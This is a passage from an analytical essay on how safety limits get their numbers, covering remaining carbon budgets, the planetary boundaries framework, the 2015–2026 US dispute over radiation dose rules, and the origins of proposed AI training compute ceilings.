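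The 1.24°C is lower than the 1.37°C that human-caused warming reached in 2025 because it is the average for 2016 to 2025. The midpoint of that decade is the start of 2021, so the formula subtracts the 213 billion tonnes that people have emitted since then. As a rough check, warming that continued from 1.37°C at 0.27°C per decade would reach 1.5°C around 2030, close to when the budget would run out.

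T_other depends heavily on policy. By 2025 the main greenhouse gases had caused about 1.63°C of warming, but other human influences, mainly air pollution particles that reflect sunlight, had offset about 0.26°C of it. Cleaner air will remove some of this cooling. The calculation assumes that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles, by 80%. Depending on the actual cuts, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller. That is more than the whole 130 billion, so a failure to cut methane could use up the carbon dioxide budget even with no extra carbon dioxide emissions.

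### Choosing the odds

The budget of 130 billion tonnes gives only a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. Forster and colleagues also calculated budgets for other probabilities, in billions of tonnes counted from the start of 2026.

| Chance of staying below the target | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 1,210 | 2,300 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
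| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

At present rates, a budget of 480 billion tonnes would last more than eleven years, while the world used up a budget of 10 billion before the end of March 2026. The budgets differ because scientists don't know k exactly. The table's 10% budget for 1.5°C implies a k of about 0.23°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, and its 90% budget implies about 0.70°C. Being surer of meeting the target requires planning for a climate that responds more strongly to emissions.

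The largest 1.5°C budget is 48 times the smallest, while the largest 2°C budget is less than four times the smallest, although the uncertainty about k is the same. Counted from the start of 2021, both sets vary about threefold, from 230 to 700 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and from 820 to 2,520 billion for 2°C. Subtracting 220 billion tonnes from each budget for past emissions and feedbacks removes almost all of the smallest but a much smaller share of the others. As the world gets closer to any temperature target, the chosen odds of meeting it make a larger relative difference to the remaining budget.

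The percentages also overstate how safe the smaller budgets are, because they cover only the uncertainty in k. When Forster and colleagues include other uncertainties, such as how much warming is still to come from past emissions, some of the strictest budgets become negative. A negative budget means people have already emitted too much and would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air to meet the target.

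Climate science can supply the numbers in the table, but someone still has to choose a row, and the Paris Agreement doesn't specify one. Most headlines use the 50% row. A toxicologist wouldn't accept even odds of exceeding a safe dose, but narrowly missing the 1.5°C target is less serious than poisoning someone, because warming of 1.6°C is only somewhat worse. The case for better odds is stronger for 2°C, since a climate sensitive enough to exceed that target could exceed it by a wide margin.

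### Why the estimates keep changing

In 2021 the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The 2026 figure is about 370 billion lower, at roughly 130 billion. Emissions used up roughly 250 billion tonnes, and scientists' revisions to their estimates removed about 120 billion more, nearly as much as the budget that remains. The largest revision, about 100 billion tonnes, came from new models in which air pollution had been offsetting more warming than scientists thought. Newer emissions scenarios took off about 10 billion, and unexpectedly high temperatures in recent years also reduced the budget.

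Revisions can also increase the budget. The 2025 estimate was again 130 billion tonnes, even though the world emitted about 42 billion more that year. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. One reason was a new version of a British temperature record, which slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

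The budget is so sensitive because it is a small difference between large numbers. A change of 0.01°C in T_now changes the budget by 0.01 / 0.45 × 1,000, or about 22 billion tonnes, which is half a year of emissions. If T_now were 1.30°C instead of 1.24°C, almost nothing would be left. Forster and colleagues give a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5°C for T_now.

The Global Carbon Project, an international network that tallies emissions every year, published another estimate in November. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gives a remaining budget of 150 billion tonnes. It seems odd that this is larger than Forster and colleagues' 130 billion from ten months earlier, since Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that total emissions are expected to reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026. The announcement includes no derivation of the figure, but averaging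 the two older estimates, updated to the start of 2027, gives nearly the same number. By then, the IPCC's 500 billion will have fallen to about 207 billion and Forster and colleagues' 130 billion to about 87 billion, for an average of 147 billion.

The same method reproduces the network's previous estimate, which Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists as 170 billion tonnes. If the network used this method, the extra 20 billion tonnes in November came from giving half the weight to a 2021 estimate that newer research has revised downwards. The increase would then not be evidence that the climate is less sensitive than Forster and colleagues think.

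A regulator who enforced the latest estimate each year would have to keep changing everyone's allowance, sometimes by more than a year's emissions. Keeping the 2021 budget would have allowed far too much. But the estimates all support the same general direction of policy. Even if 250 billion tonnes were left at the start of 2026, emissions falling in a straight line would have to reach zero by about the end of 2037, and no major economy is on such a path.

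### Dividing the budget among countries

Governments have never agreed on how to divide the global budget. An equal division of 130 billion tonnes among 8.2 billion people gives each person about 16 tonnes, to last until the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive 22 billion tonnes. A division by current emissions would give it 42 billion, because the Global Carbon Project puts its share of fossil emissions at 32%. India, with 18% of the people and less than a tenth of the emissions, would get about 23 billion tonnes if the budget were divided by population and less than 13 billion if it were divided by emissions.

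A third approach also counts past emissions. The 2009 finding strengthens the case for it, because a tonne emitted by a British factory in 1900 contributes about as much to peak warming as a tonne emitted by an Indian power station today. If everything people have ever emitted were divided equally, the United States and much of Europe would have used up their shares long ago. Rich countries can reply that nobody in 1900 knew about the damage, though that doesn't excuse the large share emitted since 1990. Scientific evidence can't settle which of these rules is fair.

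The Paris Agreement lets each government write its own pledge instead of dividing the global carbon budget among countries, so nothing makes the pledges add up to that budget. A country can still bind itself, as Britain did with its Climate Change Act of 2008, which requires the government to set legal caps on national emissions for successive five-year periods. The Act shows that such a cap can work as domestic law, but Britain chose the size of its own share.

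The dispute over how to share the carbon budget now matters less for 1.5°C, because the whole world has only about three years of emissions left to divide. It still matters for 2°C, where the budget for a 50% chance of staying below that limit would last about 25 years at the present rate.

### Removing carbon dioxide after overspending

The formula implies that the world could exceed the budget and later make up for it by removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for every excess tonne. This assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting one warms it. Forster and colleagues consider this likely for small excesses, but in some climate models the assumption becomes less accurate for large ones. If removal has the smaller effect, returning to the target will require removing more than a tonne for every excess tonne.

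Even if removing a tonne of CO2 cooled the planet as much as emitting one warms it, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes. According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal methods, which exclude tree planting, each year offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions. At that rate, removing that much would take about 100,000 years. New forests absorb far more, but permanent deforestation releases about twice as much as they absorb.

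## Planetary boundaries and the cautious end of the uncertainty range

In 2009, the year climate scientists worked out the carbon budget, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues made a much broader proposal in *Planetary Boundaries*. They identified nine natural processes that keep conditions on Earth stable, and tried to estimate how far people could safely disturb each one. Their standard was the Holocene, the roughly 10,000 years of mild and steady climate since the last ice age. Farming and cities developed in that climate, and nobody knows whether a modern society could do without it. The Holocene standard was stricter than the German council's tolerable window, which also allowed the higher temperatures of the Eemian.

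### Threshold, zone and boundary

For each process, Rockström and colleagues chose a control variable, a measurable quantity that stands in for the whole process. They estimated the range in which a dangerous threshold might lie, called it the zone of uncertainty, and set the boundary at its safe end. The boundary is a human choice about how close to go to the threshold, which, if it exists, is a property of the planet. The distance between the two also gives governments time to react to early signs of trouble.

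| Process | Control variable | Boundary | Far end of the zone | Level at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 350 | 550 | 387 |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation with a shell-forming mineral, as a share of the pre-industrial level | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| Ozone loss | Thinning of the ozone layer outside the polar regions | 5% | 10% | within the boundary |
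| Nitrogen | Taken from the air by industry and farming, million tonnes a year | 35 | about 49 | about 120 |
| Phosphorus | Flow into the sea, as a multiple of the natural flow | 10 | 100 | 8–9 |
| Fresh water | Consumption, cubic kilometres a year | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| Land use | Share of ice-free land under crops | 15% | 20% | 12% |
| Loss of species | Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 | 100 or more |

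Nitrogen and phosphorus count as one process. Rockström and colleagues could not propose a number for the other two of the nine, chemical pollution and aerosols (fine particles in the air). They had some confidence in only three of their boundaries and described some of the others as best guesses. No law enforces any of the boundaries.

### 350 parts per million

The zone for carbon dioxide came mainly from the history of ice sheets. Geological records suggest that Earth was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. If so, raising it back into the range from 350 to 550 could eventually melt some of the large polar ice sheets. But an existing ice sheet cools its surroundings by reflecting sunlight, so it may survive at a concentration too high for a new one to form. Rockström (2009) acknowledges in *Supplementary Information* that scientists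 had not agreed on this point.

Two other arguments supported 350. Arctic sea ice, glaciers and coral reefs were already in retreat at 387 parts per million. Most climate models also left out slow changes, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, that add to warming over centuries. With these included, doubling carbon dioxide might eventually warm the planet by 6°C instead of 3°C. If S is the warming from a doubling, a concentration of C parts per million eventually causes

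warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

| Concentration, parts per million | Warming if S is 3°C | Warming if S is 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.0°C | 1.9°C |
| 450 | 2.1°C | 4.1°C |
| 550 | 2.9°C | 5.8°C |

At the boundary, warming stays below 2°C even with the slow changes.

In *Planetary boundaries* (2015), Steffen, Richardson and colleagues lowered the upper end of the uncertainty zone for carbon dioxide from 550 to 450 parts per million and left the boundary at 350. The concentration had reached about 399, and they cited worse heatwaves, more heavy rain and faster loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. These observations show that harm was under way at about 400, which makes a zone reaching to 550 look too generous, but they don't locate a threshold at 450. The revision mainly made the concentration at the time look more alarming, because 399 is a quarter of the way across the old zone and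 halfway across the new one. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold* gives a figure of 423 for 2025, which is almost three quarters of the way across the new zone.

The choice of control variable matters even more. Climate has a second control variable, the extra energy trapped by all human influences combined, measured in watts per square metre. Its boundary is 1, and its zone of uncertainty ends at 1.5. The estimate for 2011 was 2.3, well above that zone, though the uncertainty ran from 1.1 to 3.3. Steffen and colleagues consider this the more fundamental measure, but their diagram of the nine boundaries uses carbon dioxide, which places the climate inside the zone of uncertainty rather than in the high-risk area beyond it.

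### Boundaries without a global threshold

A zone around a threshold makes sense for ice sheets, but Rockström and colleagues thought a global threshold for farmland unlikely. Clearing part of the Amazon might tip the rest of the forest into savanna, and clearing land anywhere can weaken the planet's ability to absorb carbon, but they knew of no global share of land used for crops at which conditions suddenly change. They still proposed a limit of 15%, without giving a calculation for it.

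Steffen and colleagues changed the control variable for land to the share of original forest still standing, and set the boundary at 75%. This averages separate boundaries of 85% for tropical and far northern forests and 50% for temperate forests, whose loss affects the climate less. The share still standing worldwide was 62%. Land use therefore went from inside its boundary in 2009 to beyond it in 2015 largely because the control variable had changed.

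Nitrogen from fertiliser washes into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. Rockström and colleagues called their 35 million tonnes "a first guess only". The 2015 figure, 62 million tonnes, came from an analysis that started from a strict standard for water quality. Steffen and colleagues checked it against their separate boundary for phosphorus fertiliser, 6.2 million tonnes, using the fact that crops contain about 11.8 times as much nitrogen as phosphorus:

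6.2 × 11.8 = 73 million tonnes

The two results are fairly close, which suggests the new boundary is more than a guess. People were using about 150 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, far more than either version of the boundary allowed.

The boundary for extinctions has much less evidence behind it. About one species per million dies out naturally each year, and the group set the boundary at ten times that rate. Toxicologists use a factor of ten to make a limit stricter when they are uncertain, but here it made the boundary looser. Legal Planet's *How useful are “planetary boundaries”?* (2009), a post on a law blog, called the number "a complete shot in the dark" and complained that readers could easily pick up such figures but miss the uncertainty around them.

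The phosphorus boundary is also loose. Models suggested that a sustained inflow only 20% above the natural rate could have caused past episodes in which much of the ocean lost its oxygen. Rockström and colleagues nevertheless allowed ten times the natural rate, because such an episode would take more than a thousand years to develop.

### Comparison with a safety factor

Toxicologists divide a NOAEL by 100, whereas Rockström and colleagues estimated the range in which harm might begin and took its lower end. They had little choice, because they could not run dose experiments on the planet. The nearest thing to a harmless dose of carbon dioxide is the pre-industrial concentration of 280 parts per million, and dividing that by 100 would give a limit too low for the world's plants to survive.

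The margins can still be compared by looking at the rise above 280. The middle of the 2009 zone, 450, is a rise of 170, and the boundary is a rise of 70:

170 / 70 = 2.4

The boundary is therefore a factor of 2.4 below the middle estimate of the threshold. A factor of 100 would have allowed a rise of 1.7 parts per million, less than people now add in a year.

One advantage of a zone is that better evidence can move the boundary in either direction, as it did for nitrogen, whereas the default factor of 100 stays the same however much toxicologists learn about the threshold. But scientists can draw a zone only around a threshold they already suspect. The Antarctic ozone hole took them by surprise, and manufacturers had thought the chemicals responsible were harmless. Safety factors have the same weakness, as bisphenol A showed.

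The width of the zone is itself a judgement. Suppose that uncertainty about the ice-sheet threshold follows a bell curve centred on 450. If the "give or take 100" is one standard deviation, there is a 16% chance that the threshold lies below 350. If it is two, the chance is about 2%. Rockström and colleagues do not say which they mean. Rockström's supplement calls the approach "strongly precautionary", but also mentions that environmental regulators often work with a risk of one in 10,000. On the narrower of these two curves, a chance that small would require a boundary of

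450 − 3.72 × 50 = 264 parts per million

which is below the pre-industrial level. Nobody should trust a bell curve that far from its centre, but the calculation shows how much the word "safe" depends on the odds someone has chosen.

The geographer Noel Castree objects that supporters of a "safe operating space" present an idea about values as if it followed from the facts. Rockström and colleagues did write that choosing a safe distance involves judgements about how societies deal with risk. But in the supplement they also say the boundaries should be non-negotiable, and criticise the German council for giving economic costs equal weight. These positions are hard to defend together. An ice sheet's response to warming isn't negotiable, but a government can reasonably ask whether to accept a 2% or a 16% chance of losing one, and what the lower chance would cost.

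### From three boundaries crossed to seven

By 2009 the world had crossed three planetary boundaries: climate, loss of species and nitrogen. Land use became the fourth in 2015. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) added fresh water and "novel entities", meaning synthetic chemicals and other things that would not exist without people, to the list of crossed boundaries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research now publishes an annual update, the Planetary Health Check, which added ocean acidification in 2025.

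The institute published the next edition, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, on 21 September 2026. Seven boundaries are still crossed, all by more than in any earlier record, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). Only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate, the living world, nitrogen and phosphorus, and novel entities in the high-risk zone.

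The rise from three to seven overstates how fast conditions have worsened, because scientists changed some of the measures and quantified boundaries that previously had no number. The count also understates the problem in one respect, because Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that the world had crossed none of the others, which was already false in 2009. They expected most interactions between the processes to shrink the safe space. A drier climate, for example, leaves less land fit for farming. Toxicologists face the same difficulty with chemical mixtures, and neither group has a general method for tightening its limits to account for interactions.

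### Whether the thresholds exist

If a process has no global threshold, the zone of uncertainty cannot represent uncertainty about where that threshold lies. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* recounts that ecologists once found it easier to produce sudden shifts in models than to observe them in nature. They have since recorded such shifts in lakes, coral reefs and regional climates. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* considers the case for climate tipping points settled, but reports that the existence of a tipping point for life on the whole planet is still disputed.

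Supporters of the framework reply that local collapses can add up to a global problem, and that forests and soils help keep the climate away from its thresholds. Both points are sound, but neither implies a particular global limit. If a million lakes each have a threshold at a different level of pollution, total damage rises gradually as pollution increases, as it does when people's thresholds for a chemical differ. The damage also depends on where the pollution goes. Steffen and colleagues found that a few farming regions account for most of the excess fertiliser, and that moving some of it to poorer soils could raise harvests while reducing the damage.

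Richardson and colleagues largely conceded the argument about thresholds in 2023. They wrote that boundaries do not mark single thresholds, and renamed the zone of uncertainty the "zone of increasing risk". This description is easier to defend, but it changes what the boundary means. If risk rises gradually across the zone, the safe end is the point where someone has decided that the risk becomes too large to accept.

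Critics also worry that a boundary permits damage up to the line. The 2009 boundary for land left room for about 400 million hectares of new cropland, an area larger than India, and Rockström and colleagues expected farmers to use it within decades. Some of this land was abandoned farmland, but some was in Brazil's species-rich cerrado savanna.

Aerosols are a worse case. Steffen and colleagues reported that aerosols kill about 7.2 million people a year, yet set a boundary only for South Asia, at a level meant to protect the monsoon. In 2026 the Planetary Health Check counts aerosols as one of the two safe processes. Steffen and colleagues say they never meant the framework to replace local rules, which is a fair answer as long as those rules exist. Radiation regulators deal with harm below the limit by adding a duty to keep doses well under it.

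The last objection is that the world has been beyond several boundaries for decades without collapsing. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* considers a 2015 boundary for keeping wildlife populations at 90% of their original abundance, with an uncertainty range extending down to 30%. Much of the world's land is already below 90%, but most ecosystems still function, so either the effects are delayed or the boundary is too cautious.

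Delay is a good explanation for the lack of dramatic change since carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, because large ice sheets take centuries to melt. The boundary is also at the safe end of the uncertainty range, where nothing dramatic should usually happen, so a few quiet decades are weak evidence against it.

Delay is a less convincing explanation for the living world. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues replaced the wildlife measure, whose link to the planet's functioning is poorly understood, with the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent. The boundary is 10% of the Holocene level, the high-risk zone starts at 20%, and people now take 30%. By this measure the world crossed the boundary in the late nineteenth century, when it had fewer than 2 billion people, and it now feeds more than 8 billion. Other species have suffered enormous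 damage in that time, so the boundary may be a sensible place to start worrying about them. But unless its supporters say how long the delay could last, further stability can't count against their claim that crossing the boundary endangers human societies.

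## The dispute over radiation rules in the United States, 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received three petitions asking it to abandon the linear no-threshold model (LNT), on which American radiation rules had rested for more than half a century. The petitioners argued for hormesis, the theory that small doses are good for people, which Edward Calabrese also holds. They asked the NRC to raise the yearly limit for workers from 50 to 100 mSv and the limit for the public from 1 to 100 mSv. They also wanted to end the lower limits for pregnant women and children, and to abolish the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), because they saw no reason to reduce a beneficial dose.

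The risk of granting the petitioners' request for the public depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. The NRC calculates that 1 mSv a year for 70 years adds 0.35 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. If risk rises in proportion to dose, 100 mSv a year over the same period would add 35 points, whereas it would add none if the petitioners were right.

The NRC denied the petitions in August 2021. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis and noted that no authoritative scientific body supported the theory as a basis for regulation. The burden of proof was on the petitioners because the NRC had decided in 1991 to use LNT unless someone produced convincing evidence of a threshold.

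### What the worker studies found

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) measures the risk of slow exposure directly, using the dosimeter records of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States who are followed over time. Its 2023 analysis covered 309,932 workers, of whom about 28,000 had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%).

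At 100 mGy, that is an increase of about 5%. The slope is at least as steep as the 41% per gray that Upton reported for the atomic-bomb survivors, so the study does not support the ICRP's practice of halving the risk for slow exposure. About a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers, and raising that fraction by 5% adds roughly one death per 100 people, twice as many as the ICRP's coefficient predicts. When the researchers left out everyone who had received more than 100 mGy, the estimated slope roughly doubled, though the margin of error also grew.

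A sceptic can accept all these figures and still doubt the conclusion. Most of the workers had much lower doses, and at 20 mGy the predicted increase is only 1%. The researchers had no records of who smoked, and a small difference in smoking between workers with high and low doses could produce or hide an effect of that size. Excluding lung cancer made little difference, which is good evidence that smoking doesn't explain the whole trend. But a straight line could fit the data as a whole even if there were a threshold at 10 or 20 mGy.

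The Million Person Study is gathering similar records on about a million Americans, including nuclear plant workers, industrial radiographers and soldiers who took part in bomb tests. According to Nuclear News, the results of both studies so far support a straight-line relationship for some types of cancer, even at low doses. People who believe in a threshold can point to the other types, but defenders of LNT can reply that each type has far fewer cases than all cancers together, so even a very large study will miss some real effects.

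### The case for a threshold or a benefit

Advocates of a threshold often cite the coast of Kerala in India, where the sand contains radioactive thorium. Researchers who followed about 70,000 residents reported in 2009 that the rate of cancers other than leukaemia fell by 13% per gray, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 58% fall to a 46% rise. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit, no effect, or the 41% rise per gray among the atomic bomb survivors.

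The other main argument, from cell biology, is that cells repair damaged DNA and that a small dose can stimulate these defences. The NRC accepts that such responses complicate the straight-line model of risk, but its staff argued in 2012 that a threshold would exist only if repair were complete at low doses or if a single track of radiation could not cause damage. If cells repaired 99% of the damage, the remaining 1% could still rise in proportion to the dose, so repair is a better argument for a shallower slope than for a threshold.

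The NRC also cites a 2020 review of low-dose research, *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies*, which concluded that a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 10 mSv. Neither side can expect a decisive study below that dose soon, so the regulator's choice of default determines which side has to prove its case.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025, President Trump tried to change that default with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate radiation limits". The order, one of several intended to speed up nuclear construction, set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order claimed the two principles lack a sound scientific basis. The order also criticized them for making nuclear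 plants protect people from doses smaller than those people receive from nature.

That comparison shows that the doses are small, but it doesn't make the rules irrational. Under LNT, an extra millisievert adds the same risk whatever dose a person already receives from rocks and cosmic rays. ALARA was designed to answer the separate question of whether preventing that risk is worth the money.

In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for nuclear research, recommended eliminating ALARA and raising the limits for workers and the public. According to the NRC, the laboratory recommended a higher public limit partly to make people more willing to accept radiation.

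The Energy Department acted first, removing ALARA from its own regulations by January 2026 without a public rulemaking. Those regulations cover the department's reactors and some that contractors run, including those in a pilot programme for new designs. Loris (2026), in *The Department of Energy Ends ALARA*, welcomed the decision as a step that could make nuclear power competitive again. Representative Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, objected that "there is no safe level of radiation" (E&E News, *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard*, 2026). Her statement is stronger than the evidence, which supports LNT as a sensible assumption but can't establish it at the lowest doses.

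### Why the NRC kept the straight line

The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as potentially the biggest revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991. The proposal keeps the yearly limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. It also keeps the linear model, because the NRC found no alternative that was ready for use and backed by scientific consensus.

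The NRC also considered the determinate limits that the order had mentioned. These would be a "go/no-go" test, in which an employer need only show that each dose is below the limit. The agency already sets such limits for injuries such as skin burns, some way below a known harm threshold. It rejected them for cancer because nobody has established a threshold for it.

A definite limit for cancer might also have disappointed its supporters. The present limit for workers, 50 mSv, depends on accepting some risk. If the threshold is no higher than 10 mSv, a limit set safely below it would be less than a fifth of the present one.

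The proposal is less clear about what keeping LNT means. The NRC writes that it will use "selected aspects" of the linear model and put less emphasis on the absence of a threshold. But the linear model has no threshold by definition, because its risk reaches zero only at zero dose. The NRC also uses a linear risk coefficient to value each person-rem avoided at $5,200, a figure that has a larger role under the new rule.

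### Graded duties in place of ALARA

The proposed replacement for ALARA, a "graded approach to dose management", consists of specific duties that begin at specific doses. The NRC gives these examples for workers:

| Expected dose in a year | What applies above it |
|---|---|
| 1 mSv | The employer must train workers in radiation safety |
| 5 mSv | The employer must monitor each worker's dose |
| 50 mSv (the limit) | The employer needs a planned extension or special exposure |

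General precautions, such as surveys, warning signs and controlled access, apply at every level. The 1 mSv and 5 mSv figures are triggers for two existing duties. Only the open-ended duty to keep looking for reasonable reductions would disappear.

Employers could still use cost to decide how much protection to provide. Under guidance that the NRC plans to issue, a company could reject a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. In the earlier example of twenty workers maintaining a pump, the employer could stop after the fifth layer of shielding, knowing that the NRC accepts this reason. But the price is in 2014 dollars, so unless the agency updates it, inflation will gradually reduce the protection it justifies.

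Companies could skip the analysis for the public when they expect no member of the public to receive more than 0.25 mSv a year. The same figure would replace 0.1 mSv as the usual ceiling on doses from radioactive releases. The NRC estimates that receiving 0.25 mSv a year for 70 years would give a person a 0.09% risk of fatal cancer, compared with 0.04% at 0.1 mSv a year. A company could also request a higher public limit in a particular case, and the NRC would abolish the current 5 mSv cap on such requests.

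Relaxing the limits on releases may make little difference to most companies. EPA studies of airborne releases from 412 facilities, which the NRC cites, found that no facility exposed anyone to more than 0.1 mSv in a year, and most exposed people to no more than 0.01 mSv. Amir Bahadori, the Kansas State health physicist, told Nuclear News that the current low limits also help the industry, because they make it easy to rebut claims that power plants harm people living nearby.

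### Borrowing dose from earlier years

The proposal would let an employer exceed a worker's annual limit by using up dose that the worker did not receive in earlier years. The amount available is

250 mSv − dose in the current year and the four before it

and the total for any one year may not exceed 100 mSv. The employer must approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

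A worker who received 10 mSv in each of the past four years could receive the maximum of 100 mSv this year, because the formula gives 250 − 40 = 210 mSv. If the worker received that maximum, the formula would give 250 − 130 = 120 mSv next year, which is enough for another 100 mSv. The worker could therefore receive 200 mSv in two years, while the ICRP recommends a limit of 100 mSv over five years.

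The NRC argues in its defence that an annual limit is only a convenient fraction of a lifetime total, not the point where harm begins. Under LNT that is correct, and a career at the five-year average would total no more than a career at the present annual limit. But by that reasoning the lifetime total is what matters, and the employer would have to check only five years of it. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University who supports graded duties in general, told Nuclear News that she could not see how to extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. She also worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses.

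American rules have allowed a similar exception, the "planned special exposure", since 1991. It has the same annual maximum of 100 mSv, but employers must find out the worker's lifetime exposure history and may use it only in exceptional circumstances. No company has ever reported using one. The NRC blames the paperwork, and says companies instead add shielding or divide the work among more people. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the expected number of cancers under LNT, which supports the agency's argument. But shielding does reduce it, and a rule that makes shielding less necessary gives up that benefit.

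### Cost, caution and the fear of drift

The NRC argues that "reasonable" has become so subjective that companies, fearing enforcement, reduce doses whenever they can. It says this raises costs and discourages new uses of nuclear technology, and that the matter is urgent because of a declared energy emergency and global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence".

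The NRC estimates that the rule would save industry about $9.5 million a year and federal and state regulators another $0.9 million, which is surprisingly little for a problem of that importance. Even if all the industry savings went to the country's 95 or so power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. *NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable"* takes the figure as a sign that the change is modest. But the NRC did not quantify every benefit, and the largest may go to companies that have not built anything yet. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing plants but told McDermott that clearer rules could help developers of small reactors move faster.

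Critics fear that without ALARA, doses will drift up towards the limit. The NRC's price per person-rem gives a way to judge how large a drift would matter. Dividing the total saving by that price gives

$10.5 million / $5,200 ≈ 2,000 person-rem a year

If workers' collective dose rose by more than that, then by the agency's own calculations the harm would outweigh the estimated savings. Workers at American reactors receive less than 9,500 person-rem a year in total, or under 100 per reactor, so an increase of somewhat more than a fifth would be enough.

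The agency told McDermott that it expects remaining standards and industry practice to prevent a drift, and that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. The claim about health effects is hard to accept for workers, because someone at the limit receives 100 mSv in two years and the survivor data show excess cancers below that total. The claim about drift is more plausible, since low doses also save companies money on labour. Yet the proposed rule says that workers rarely come near the limits because of precautions "generally founded on ALARA practices". Companies that already have good habits and shielding may keep them, but designers of new reactors have neither, and any shielding they leave out will be expensive to add later.

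The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections* (2026) accuses the NRC of bending to political pressure while confirming the science behind LNT. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) asks the agency to identify the problem, quantify the benefit and consider less disruptive alternatives. One alternative would be to keep ALARA and add the $5,200 stopping point to it. The NRC considered only clarifying ALARA, but concluded that the clarification would not last because the habit of excessive caution was too well established.

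### The missed deadline

The executive order required final rules by 23 November 2026, and the NRC planned to issue this rule on that day. By July it had moved the date to 31 December, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the agency's work. The group's September update, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), gives the expected date as 17 February 2027. The NRC had not issued the rule by early December.

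The NRC did finish a related rule in October. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes how companies can now use test data from the Energy Department's demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. They must still show that their own designs meet the NRC's requirements, which for now include keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable.

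## How proposed compute ceilings got their numbers, 2023 to 2026

The NRC and its critics can argue about 50 mSv because researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people with known radiation doses. Nobody has comparable records for AI training, because the catastrophes a compute ceiling is meant to prevent have not happened. The ceilings proposed between 2023 and 2026 were chosen without such data, and they span a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

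Two other numbers come from law: the triggers of 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's order of October 2023, since revoked, and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, neither of which prohibits anything. The order introduced the first compute threshold in force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Its figure was about five times the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. California's legislators reused the figure in the bill SB 1047, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The European Union chose 10^25 to catch models of roughly GPT-4's size, according to *Compute Thresholds*, from the EA Crux Project's online wiki. If that is right, the EU's number reflects how large models were when officials wrote the law and gives little indication of where harm begins.

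### 10^24: below the models of the day

In November 2023, Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under this draft, governments would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. GPT-4, which was already in use, was about 20 times over the ceiling, so the treaty would have outlawed it.

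A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), recommends the same ceiling. It argues that better hardware had driven much of AI's progress and that new algorithms keep making models more powerful for the same compute. Those are good reasons for a ceiling that can be lowered later, but they would justify 10^23 or 10^25 equally well. The treaty describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and has governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them.

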